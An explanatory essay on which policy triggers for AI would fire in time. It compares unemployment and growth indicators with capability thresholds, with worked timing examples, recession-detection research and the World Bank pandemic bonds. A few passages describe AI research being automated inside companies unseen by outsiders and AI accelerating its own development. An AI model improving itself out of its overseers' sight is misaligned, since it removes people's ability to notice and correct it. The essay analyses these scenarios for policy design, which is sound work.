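# Economic and Capability Triggers for AI Policy: Which Would Act in Time

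## What a policy trigger is, and why AI's abilities and its economic effects can diverge

A policy trigger is a rule, set in advance, that starts a policy when a measured quantity (the indicator) crosses a stated level (the threshold). The policy it starts, such as a payment, a tax or a new power for a regulator, is the trigger's action. Several proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) use triggers. Some would start paying people when unemployment passes a certain point or when company profits become enormous. Others would require developers to add safeguards, or let a government stop a release, once tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. All of them depend on an indicator that moves early enough, and AI's abilities have lately grown much faster than its effects on jobs and output.

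Unemployment insurance in the United States includes a familiar policy trigger. Workers who lose their jobs receive payments for a limited number of weeks, but under a programme called Extended Benefits, which dates from 1970, the payments last longer when unemployment in their state is high. The indicator is the state's unemployment rate, the threshold is a level written into law, and the action is the extra weeks of payment. In principle, the extension takes effect in a recession without a new vote. In practice, the triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of them, as Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out in its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026). A trigger with a sensible indicator and a useful action can therefore still leave the legislature to act in a hurry.

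### Why governments commit in advance

The simplest reason to pass a law beforehand is that legislation is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reckons that Congress can take several years to act, while AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Passing the law early moves the drafting and bargaining to a time when delay does little harm. That gets the longest wait out of the way, though measurement and delivery still take time afterwards. Many American states, for example, needed months to carry out the pandemic's emergency benefit extensions.

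Agreement is also easier before anyone knows who will lose. While it is unclear which occupations or regions AI will hit, support for displaced workers is like insurance that anyone might need. Once the losses have occurred, people who escaped them would be paying for those who did not, and the firms that gained would have money and a reason to oppose the support.

People who disagree about the future can still agree on a trigger. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* compares Amodei's prediction of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years with Goldman Sachs's forecast of a rise of about half a percentage point while workers adjust. People with such different forecasts are unlikely to agree on a large programme that starts today. They might agree on one that starts only if unemployment reaches 10%, since anyone who believes Goldman's forecast expects never to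 pay for it.

Amodei himself acknowledges a real case against writing rules early. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic preferred to ask only for transparency from developers, because binding rules written before the dangers had taken shape could have created pointless paperwork while missing the actual risks. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A trigger partly avoids this problem because lawmakers choose the action now but make its start depend on later evidence. They still have to guess which quantity will show the problem, and at what level. A later legislature can also repeal the rule, possibly just before the trigger is met.

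### Economic triggers and capability thresholds

Most of the proposals fall into two groups. An economic trigger uses profits, employment, wages, productivity or output as its indicator. A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which stated safeguards or limits become required.

Anthropic published two policy papers on the same day in June 2026, one using economic triggers and the other capability triggers. The *Economic Policy Framework* proposes government support that grows as unemployment reaches roughly 5%, then 10%, then some unprecedented level. It uses the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger" because the figure is regular, widely understood and a direct measure of the labour market's health. The *Advanced AI Framework* would have developers test their most capable models for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with authority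 to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. These thresholds determine only which models must be tested. The test results would justify blocking a model, since a model can use a great deal of computing power without being dangerous.

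Anthropic wrote both papers and sells the product they are about. Fortune (2026) reported in the same week that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI were each moving towards a public offering of shares. Anthropic therefore has an interest in where the thresholds lie. For instance, its scheme introduces new taxes to support people without work only at the highest level of unemployment, and the uniform rules it calls for on the pace of displacement would also bind its competitors. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that any firm that slows down alone loses the market to the others, and it has also promised $350 million for economic research and fellowships. Its interest is a reason to examine the numbers in the proposals rather than take them as neutral, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

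The two papers could lead to opposite conclusions about the same month. The pace of AI capabilities and the pace of diffusion are separate uncertainties, and Anthropic concedes both on the web page that introduces the papers, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (which shares its title with Amodei's essay).

### Diffusion and takeoff

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms and households. A new ability can exist from the day a developer finishes training a model, but it affects the economy only after people start using it and then use it well.

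Trying AI is quicker than putting it to heavy use. By mid-2026 nearly half of American workers had used AI tools in some way, according to estimates used by the Stanford researchers discussed below. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that adoption by firms was growing rapidly but that most used AI lightly or not at all. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, sorted companies into three groups in remarks reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Most have not yet applied AI at scale. Some have hired many people to work out how to use it and so have temporarily become less productive. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. Furman added that even if the models never improved again, the economy would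 so far have used only a small part of what they can do.

Firms then have to reorganise to get much benefit from the technology. Before electrification, factories were built around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described how electric power made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign the building and the work inside it. Replacing the steam engine with an electric one and keeping the belts would have brought little benefit. Many offices that give staff a chatbot and change nothing else are probably at about that stage.

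Regulation also played a part in that history. According to Rinehart, the change came only after 1914–17, when looser rules left room to experiment with new production methods. Medicine is a modern example. By Amodei's figures, a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the approval process. If an AI system designed an excellent drug this week, the drug would generate no sales and improve no patient's health for most of that time.

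Finally, a new technology needs complementary investment in the equipment, skills and procedures that make it profitable. Some of this is physical. The New York Fed (2026) put the capital commitments of six major AI firms in 2025 at roughly $300 billion, spread over chip supply, power grids and specialised labour. The rest is harder to see because it consists of employees' time. A firm that pays people to retrain and rebuild its procedures records the cost at once and the benefit later, so its measured productivity first falls and then rises. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. If a policy trigger uses productivity as its indicator, the early reading can therefore fall because firms have begun to take the technology seriously.

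Electricity may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will affect the economy. AI reaches new users through an internet connection, and it keeps improving while firms are still adapting to the previous version. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI testing organisation METR quoted in Transformer, says nobody knows the limit of its abilities. Sufficiently capable systems could also do some of the work of reorganising firms. The history of electrification shows that AI's economic effects could take decades to appear, but it doesn't establish that they will.

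In a fast takeoff, AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, before firms and governments can adjust. In a slow takeoff, the same increase takes years or decades, and weaker systems change the economy along the way. Even when the increase takes several years, economic statistics can lag behind it if firms are slow to adopt AI.

### The gap in late 2026

AI capability has been accelerating for some time. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and in data that run to December 2025, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Epoch also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch's index has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to a particular amount of work or money. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the landmark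 of early 2026, was easier to interpret. It proved so capable in cybersecurity that Amodei says it could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He took it as grounds for moving from transparency to binding tests. By then, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it.

The unemployment rate was 4.3% when Anthropic proposed it as a trigger in June. By November it had fallen to 4.0%, with payrolls almost unchanged at 6,000 fewer jobs, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). The fall is less encouraging than it looks because the labour force also shrank by about 178,000 people that month, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Statisticians count people as unemployed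 only if they are looking for work, so the rate drops when unemployed people stop looking. But at least one of the economists Rainey quotes read the same report as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire.

AI has helped keep unemployment low by raising spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. He fed in the spending on data centres and their equipment above its earlier trend. This extra spending had reached 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) by the third quarter of 2026, but about one percentage point of it went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to domestic output, so the building boom alone raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Share prices also rose, making households richer and readier to spend. Together, the two effects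 raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by roughly 0.3 percentage points.

Furman warns that this is only one model, not the definitive truth, but the direction of the effect matters more here than its exact size. So far the AI boom has lowered unemployment, moving it further from any threshold a legislature might set. If the boom ended and the share gains vanished, the effect in Furman's model would roughly reverse, and unemployment would rise somewhat even if AI had replaced no workers.

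His simulation leaves out the effect that matters most in the long run, higher productivity. Furman thinks this effect has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues are more sceptical, and attribute the recent pickup in American productivity to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant impact on the US labour market yet. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. The two statements are compatible, since Amodei was describing a possible future rather than the present.

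The best candidate for an early effect is a fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), mainly because firms hired fewer young workers, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed group still grew by about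 4%. A change of this kind barely affects the national unemployment rate.

Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, argued in *Looking for the Ladder* that the pattern in an earlier version of the study was the predictable result of a sharp rise in interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains after adjusting for each occupation's exposure to rates. This is a decent answer to the interest-rate explanation, but it doesn't resolve other doubts that the Stanford economists raise themselves: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one.

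Suppose a legislature had nevertheless set a trigger on this gap at 15%. On the measure the Stanford economists now use, it would have fired on the data for July 2025, when there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. Nobody could have shown whether AI had caused the gap to reach the threshold.

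## What it means for a trigger to fire in time

A trigger fires in time if its policy takes effect by the date people need it. As a condition:

firing date + time to act ≤ date of need

The time to act is the time from when a trigger fires to when the policy is working. It includes steps such as signing people up and sending them money, or ordering a developer to add a safeguard and waiting for it to comply. Lead time is the time from when the trigger fires to when the policy is needed. A trigger that fires one month before people need money has a positive lead time, but it is too late if the agency takes two months to pay them.

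### From a new ability to a working policy

An economic trigger fires near the end of a long chain of events. A developer finishes training a model that can do something new. The developer's staff start using it, which is called internal deployment. Someone measures what the model can do. The developer releases it, other firms adopt it, and jobs or profits change. The change appears in a statistic, the statistic crosses the threshold, and the policy takes effect. The order of the early events can vary, since a developer may test a model before its staff use it, or release it before anyone outside has tested it. A capability threshold is based on the measurement of what the model can do, so it can fire without waiting for release, adoption, economic change or official statistics.

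Outsiders may not see the first few events. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the systems most relevant to speeding up AI research are first used inside AI companies, which could automate much of that research without anyone else knowing.

Adoption can take the longest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people may keep doing work that AI could already do as well at the same cost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts in NPR's *A new Anthropic model* that the technology will keep improving very fast but "make its way into the economy more slowly".

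Even a large economic change may not appear in the statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, official figures have understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. A growth trigger would then depend on a figure that was too low, even if it was published quickly. Figures can also be missing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) has no unemployment figure for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the survey. A law that depends on a monthly figure therefore needs to specify what happens when that figure is unavailable.

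In normal times the Bureau publishes the unemployment rate quickly. November's rate came out on 4 December, so one month is a reasonable round figure for the delay.

### A month-by-month example

Suppose a new model has a dangerous ability that is also useful to employers. The numbers here are invented, except for the starting unemployment rate of 4.3%, which was the American rate in June 2026. The developer has the model at month 0 and releases it at month 4. Layoffs begin at month 12, and unemployment then rises by 0.3 percentage points a month. A law starts payments to people without work once the rate reaches 10%. That is a rise of 5.7 points, which takes 19 months.

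| Event | Unemployment rises 0.3 points a month | Unemployment rises 0.6 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Release | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Layoffs begin | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Unemployment crosses 10% | Month 31 | Month 21.5 |
| Agency publishes the figure | Month 32 | Month 22.5 |
| Payments start | Month 34 | Month 24.5 |
| Unemployment when payments start | 10.9% | 11.8% |

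At the slower speed, the payments start three months after unemployment reaches the level at which the legislature thought they were needed. Someone who lost a job at month 12 has by then waited 22 months. If the same trigger also started a safeguard against the model's dangerous ability, and people needed that safeguard by month 6, the safeguard would come 28 months late.

A lower threshold would get payments to the unemployed sooner, but the safeguard would still come too late. At 7%, the rate would cross at month 21 and payments would start at month 24. Even a threshold of 4.4% could not fire until unemployment had begun to rise. The first higher reading would be for month 13, the agency would publish it at month 14, and the safeguard would take effect at month 16, ten months late. The ability was dangerous before anyone had lost a job to it, so no unemployment threshold could have triggered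 the safeguard in time. A test that found the ability by month 2 would have left four months to act.

If unemployment rises twice as fast, it crosses the threshold 9.5 months sooner, but the agency still needs a month to publish and two more to pay. During those three months, unemployment now rises by 1.8 points instead of 0.9. The change during a delay is the speed of the rise multiplied by the length of the delay, so the same delay does more harm when unemployment rises faster.

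A legislature could allow for this by setting the threshold lower, but it would have to choose the threshold before knowing how fast unemployment will rise. For payments to begin when unemployment is at 10%, the threshold would need to be 9.1% at the slower speed and 8.2% at the faster one.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires but nobody needs the policy, and a miss occurs when people need the policy but the trigger doesn't fire. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses and makes the trigger fire later when it does fire. Lowering it has the opposite effects.

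Economists have studied this trade-off in trying to detect recessions. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when a recession began, and on average it has announced the date 6.3 months after the start. For the Great Recession it took 11 months. The committee waits deliberately to avoid having to revise its dates.

Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, looked for a faster way to detect recessions. He built 95,832 indicators from the unemployment rate and the job vacancy rate, tried 10,000 thresholds on each, and kept only the combinations that caught all 15 American recessions between 1929 and 2025 with no false alarms. Only 1,028 indicators passed, and none of the 4,356 that used unemployment alone did.

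That result is awkward for proposals that rely mainly on the unemployment rate, as Anthropic's framework does. The comparison isn't exact, because Michaillat measured how far unemployment had risen from a recent low, whereas Anthropic's thresholds are fixed levels. A support programme also doesn't need to date recessions correctly. Still, Michaillat found that one series was not enough, even with the whole historical record and thousands of ways of processing it.

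Hindsight also makes rules look better than they are. Michaillat re-ran his method on each episode since 1978 using only earlier data. It falsely signalled a recession during the labour market slowdown of 2023–24, as did many other rules. Methods that selected the rule with the earliest first warnings in the past did worst on episodes that had not been used to select it. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found a similar drawback to early warnings among rules that had made no mistakes on past Japanese data. On average, the most precise of these rules detected recessions almost exactly as they began, with a typical error of 2.7 months either way. Rules that gave earlier warnings varied much more in their timing.

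A common protection against false alarms is to require several months of confirmation. In the invented example, suppose the law requires three monthly readings in a row at 10% or more. That condition is met at month 33 instead of month 31, and payments start at month 36, when unemployment has reached 11.5%. If a sampling error pushes the month 33 reading down to 9.9%, the count restarts, which delays payments by another three months. A three-month average, as used in the widely used Sahm rule for detecting recessions, causes less delay. It runs only one month behind a steady rise, and a single odd reading can't reset it.

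Michaillat's solution is to use two thresholds. Crossing the lower one gives an early warning that a recession may have begun, and crossing the upper one gives a final warning. In his simulation, the early warnings came 5.2 months before the NBER's announcements on average. The final warnings came 4.8 months after a recession started, only a little sooner than the NBER's announcements. An AI law could likewise start cheap preparations, such as registering recipients or hiring inspectors, at the lower threshold and the policy itself at the upper one. The preparations would shorten the time to act, and a false alarm at the lower threshold would waste little money.

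How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss. If a miss does nine times as much harm, the trigger should fire once there is more than a 10% chance that people need the policy. If the two are equally harmful, the chance should be above 50%.

The policy also determines what counts as a false alarm. The pandemic raised American unemployment from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April. A 10% trigger would have fired even though AI had nothing to do with the increase. Income support would still have reached people who needed it, but a limit on AI development would have been a mistake.

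### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The pandemic also tested a real trigger. Money had been slow to reach the countries affected by the 2014 Ebola epidemic, so the World Bank set up a fund to pay out quickly in the next major outbreak. It raised most of the fund's insurance cover by selling $320 million of bonds, with another $105 million in derivatives (World Bank, 2017). Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money to the world's poorest countries if an outbreak met conditions in the contract.

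The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth of cases in the borrowing countries, as judged by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide

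Each condition was a sensible guard against paying for an outbreak that would have died out by itself. But the contract required all of them, so the payout had to wait until the last one was met. COVID-19 had passed the case and death counts by a wide margin when the 12 weeks ended on 23 March 2020, according to Artemis, a news service that covers this kind of insurance. The World Health Organization had called the outbreak a pandemic nearly two weeks earlier. On 9 April, AIR Worldwide ruled that the growth condition was still not met. Worldwide deaths had passed 100,000 by the time Gulf Times reported the ruling.

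Cases had been growing fast enough since 31 March. AIR's calculation for any week also needed the following week's data, so its report confirming the growth was dated 16 April. On 27 April the fund's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and by 30 September it had transferred all of the money. The publication delay was 16 days, and the time to act ranged from 11 days to more than five months, depending on when a country's share arrived.

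The outbreak in the poorest countries grew from 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met to 35,195 by 24 April, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). If the first figure is from 31 March, as its share of the worldwide total suggests, cases were doubling about every eight days. At that rate, they would double about twice in the 16 days it took to confirm the growth condition.

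In the Bank's defence, those 4,653 cases were only 0.62% of the world's total, so by that measure the trigger fired early in the poorest countries' own epidemics, though countries with few tests would also have reported few cases. The payout was the most the contract allowed for a coronavirus, because the larger class of bonds committed only a sixth of its value to that risk. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and investors would presumably have charged more for looser conditions.

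The fund could also fail to pay at all. Its insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. That outbreak did receive $50 million in 2019 from a separate cash reserve, which the steering body could release at its discretion. Transfers from the reserve took only days after approval. The Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020.

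### Whether growth would come first

The pandemic bonds at least had an indicator that moved with the danger. People disagree about whether economic indicators would change before very powerful AI arrives.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in a way that anyone could check against economic data. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so it would be hard to overlook. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of past world output for times when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one around the start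 of agriculture.

Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and is nearly as useful. So an AI that could grow the economy by half in a year should come before any that could double it. If he is right, a trigger based on economic growth would give some warning.

A slow takeoff might not give much warning. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years and still be too small a part of the economy to affect GDP until shortly before it transformed it. A reply to the post, apparently by Christiano himself, gives a simple model in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output without making people any more productive. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from equalling human output to three times as much. If human output stays constant, growth in the four years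 before that is about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%. Ordinary growth in human output would bring the four-year total just past a doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But a trigger set at 10% growth would fire on the third year's figures, with only one year left before the year of doubling.

The writer of the reply thinks real growth would be more gradual than this, since people and AI systems produce more together than separately. Even so, he has raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly in cases close to the boundary. He also thinks the answer might depend on how one values AI research relative to other work, in which case an accounting convention could determine whether a growth trigger fires.

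Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He argues that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have less than 10% of the effect. His example is chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but no industry. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will build AI to be useful at every stage. Yudkowsky also thinks that regulation and reluctance would keep weaker systems out of much of the economy. He points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait is bureaucracy.

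A less catastrophic reason to expect growth to come late is that companies may automate AI research before most other work. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as university researchers, think this may well happen. AI research is mostly digital, its results are often easy to score, and the companies have a strong motive to automate it and detailed records of how their staff work. Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March.

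If AI systems took over all of this research, they could speed up their own improvement. On one set of estimates that Chan and colleagues use, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if there were no bottlenecks. A one-month publication delay would then cover ten months of progress at today's pace. The possible bottlenecks they name include months-long training runs and shortages of computing power for experiments.

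Cunningham and colleagues show how such an acceleration could happen without a similar acceleration in economic output. In their model, AI needs only a "narrow" ability, improving algorithms, to speed up its own development, while output depends on broader abilities that may improve much more slowly. They don't think the process sustains itself yet. They calculate that for it to do so, each one-point gain on Epoch's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though it is rising.

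The main argument for the opposite order is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so developers have more to gain from automating ordinary jobs. Research is also harder to automate than it looks. Epoch AI judges that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. By the time AI could do the rest, such as running experiments and coordinating with other people, it could also do most other jobs. Large waves of job loss would therefore come before any explosion in scientific progress, and everyone would notice them.

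Epoch's case is stronger for science as a whole than for AI research, which needs no laboratory animals or toxic materials. For AI research, Epoch argues separately that testing ideas takes computing power, so extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. If research effort and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and machinery are in American manufacturing, acceleration through software alone would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Nobody has a good estimate of how substitutable they are in AI research. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on computing power mixed.

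An unemployment trigger would have a fair chance of giving warning if Epoch is right, and very little chance if AI research is automated first. But that dispute is about AI that could transform the whole economy, and much less capable AI can have some dangerous abilities. Claude Mythos Preview could already threaten banks and infrastructure in early 2026, when American unemployment was still below the lowest threshold in Anthropic's framework.

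## Why sharing gains and preventing catastrophe need different timing

In the month-by-month example, an unemployment trigger started income payments three months late and a safeguard 28 months late. The safeguard's delay is worse for a reason besides its length. A government that pays late can add the money it owes for the missed months, but it has nothing to add when a safeguard arrives after the harm. This difference is the basis of an argument for giving the two policies different triggers:

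1. Back pay can largely make up for a late payment, while nothing may make up for a late safeguard.
2. A government can share gains only once they exist, while a safety measure has to come before the harm.
3. An unneeded payment costs taxpayers money, while an unneeded safety limit delays a useful technology.
4. Economic triggers therefore suit income support, and capability thresholds suit safety.

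Each premise is partly true. The exceptions matter more for income support than for safety, because much of the work needed to share gains has to happen long before the first payment.

### What back pay can restore

Suppose the programme in the example pays $1,500 a month. By month 34 the government would owe $33,000 to someone who lost a job at month 12. A cheque for that amount would replace the income, but it would not restore a home the person lost at month 20.

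Anthropic expects that 10% unemployment would end some careers early and lead families to give up plans for homes, education and retirement. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, people would use up their savings and then fall behind on rent. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre says that unemployment is a major source of lasting unhappiness and that many people find receiving welfare demeaning.

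If compensation is delayed long enough, it goes to people other than those who lost out. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point to the years from 1790 to 1830, when output per worker rose rapidly but real wages stagnated. A hand-weaver aged 25 in 1790 would have been 65 in 1830.

Ordinary unemployment insurance reduces the harm from a late national trigger because it starts when a person loses a job, whatever the national unemployment rate. The late trigger delays only the extra support. People with a legal right to a later payment might also be able to borrow against it, if lenders believed the government would pay.

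Some late safeguards are worth having too. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a model's release as well as block it, and a bank can restore its systems after a cyberattack. He thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. No later policy could undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic. The premise is therefore strongest for the worst dangers. For income support, it can justify a delay of a few months but not two years.

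### Whether the gains have to come first

A tax on AI profits raises nothing until there are profits. Support for people without work can start sooner, because governments can borrow. Anthropic calls deficit-financed support "textbook countercyclical policy" when unemployment rises quickly, though it warns that the United States may already have large deficits by then.

Some kinds of sharing work only if they begin early. Anthropic writes of its proposed investment accounts for all Americans that they "must start before disruption is visible", since the money needs years to grow. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, extend the point to education, internet access and computing power. They call this predistribution, which means giving people the means to earn an income before inequality grows. Their precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access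 to education, housing and business loans. (Huang also works at Anthropic.)

Gains can also exist where the tax system doesn't reach them. Governments get much of their revenue from taxes on work. In a formula that Irwin and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood, the most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, the maximum revenue is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and 18% when it receives 80%. Revenue would shrink just as more people needed support. A government could tax AI companies instead, but multinationals can move their profits to low-tax countries. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose a surcharge on AI use, collected where customers buy it.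 Whichever tax a government chose, it would need the law in place before the gains arrived to tax the early ones.

### Bargaining power

People might also become less able to demand a share. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI did most work more cheaply, people would no longer bring in that money. A state with automated surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt.

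*The Intelligence Curse* is modeled on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little from building schools. But outcomes vary widely. *The Intelligence Curse* itself quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues, who use the same analogy, list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

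Ross (2015), reviewing hundreds of studies, found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, but this doesn't show that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept that existing democracies have mostly escaped the resource curse, but they expect AI's version to be harder to resist, because AI won't run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers.

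*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. Huang and Manning argue that by the time such a pledge took effect, the companies might be too powerful to tax and citizens too weak to insist on payment. If they are right, a trigger that waits for large economic effects may fire when nobody can enforce it.

Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of state revenue that comes from AI companies. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A rise in the AI share towards the oil states' figures would show the curse taking hold. It would be a poor trigger for starting to share gains, since on their theory people would already have lost much of their influence by then.

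Other writers think people would keep enough power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies are political. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that rich democracies already have taxes and safety nets. Scarce resources and the fear of discouraging work now limit them, and automation should ease both constraints. But Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that greed and competition between states persist at every level of wealth, so people without power should doubt that an arrangement in their favour will last.

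Pensioners are some evidence for the optimists. The Uehiro Centre notes that many retired people already live on a form of basic income. They have kept it even though employers no longer need them. But their pensions still depend on younger people's work. No democracy has yet governed a population whose labour it didn't need, so we can't tell from history whether the optimists are right.

The argument can affect timing even if it is only possibly right, because passing a law while workers still have leverage does little harm if they turn out to keep it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing the lost leverage by giving each citizen a key to some computing power that only that person could activate or lease out. Citizens could then withhold computing power much as workers can withhold labour.

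### The cost of false alarms

An unneeded payment costs taxpayers money and may discourage some people from working, although Anthropic cites evidence that longer unemployment benefits had little such effect in the Great Recession or the pandemic. The household that receives the payment can still use it. Limiting a model unnecessarily holds back whatever people would have done with it, including medical research.

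Even so, many false alarms are acceptable from a safety trigger if a miss would be far worse. But if the trigger fires at a 10% chance of danger, as in the earlier nine-to-one example, nine in ten alarms are false. If the alarms are independent, the chance that the first five are all false is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A legislature would probably see five pointless delays before the trigger proved useful, and it might well repeal the rule before then. Even a correct alarm can look false, because no disaster occurs if the safeguard works.

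People also relax after a run of good luck. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

A bad rule can also survive. Lawfare cites the environmental reviews that American law requires for many federal projects. An average review may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and there is little information on its benefits, yet the requirement persists. Lawfare recommends a sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless evidence justifies renewing it.

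A smaller action also makes false alarms easier to tolerate. People will accept many more of them from a threshold that adds a month of testing than from one that bans a model.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Lawmakers who want fewer false alarms can wait until they understand a technology better, but the technology may become hard to change in the meantime. This is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become clear only as people build them into products, use them widely and organise businesses around them. Changing the technology then means changing those products, uses and businesses too.

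Collingridge thought that governments could still control technology if they preferred decisions whose mistakes would come to light quickly and cost little to correct. Readers may miss this part of his work, since *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that writers on responsible innovation cite him far more than they engage with his ideas.

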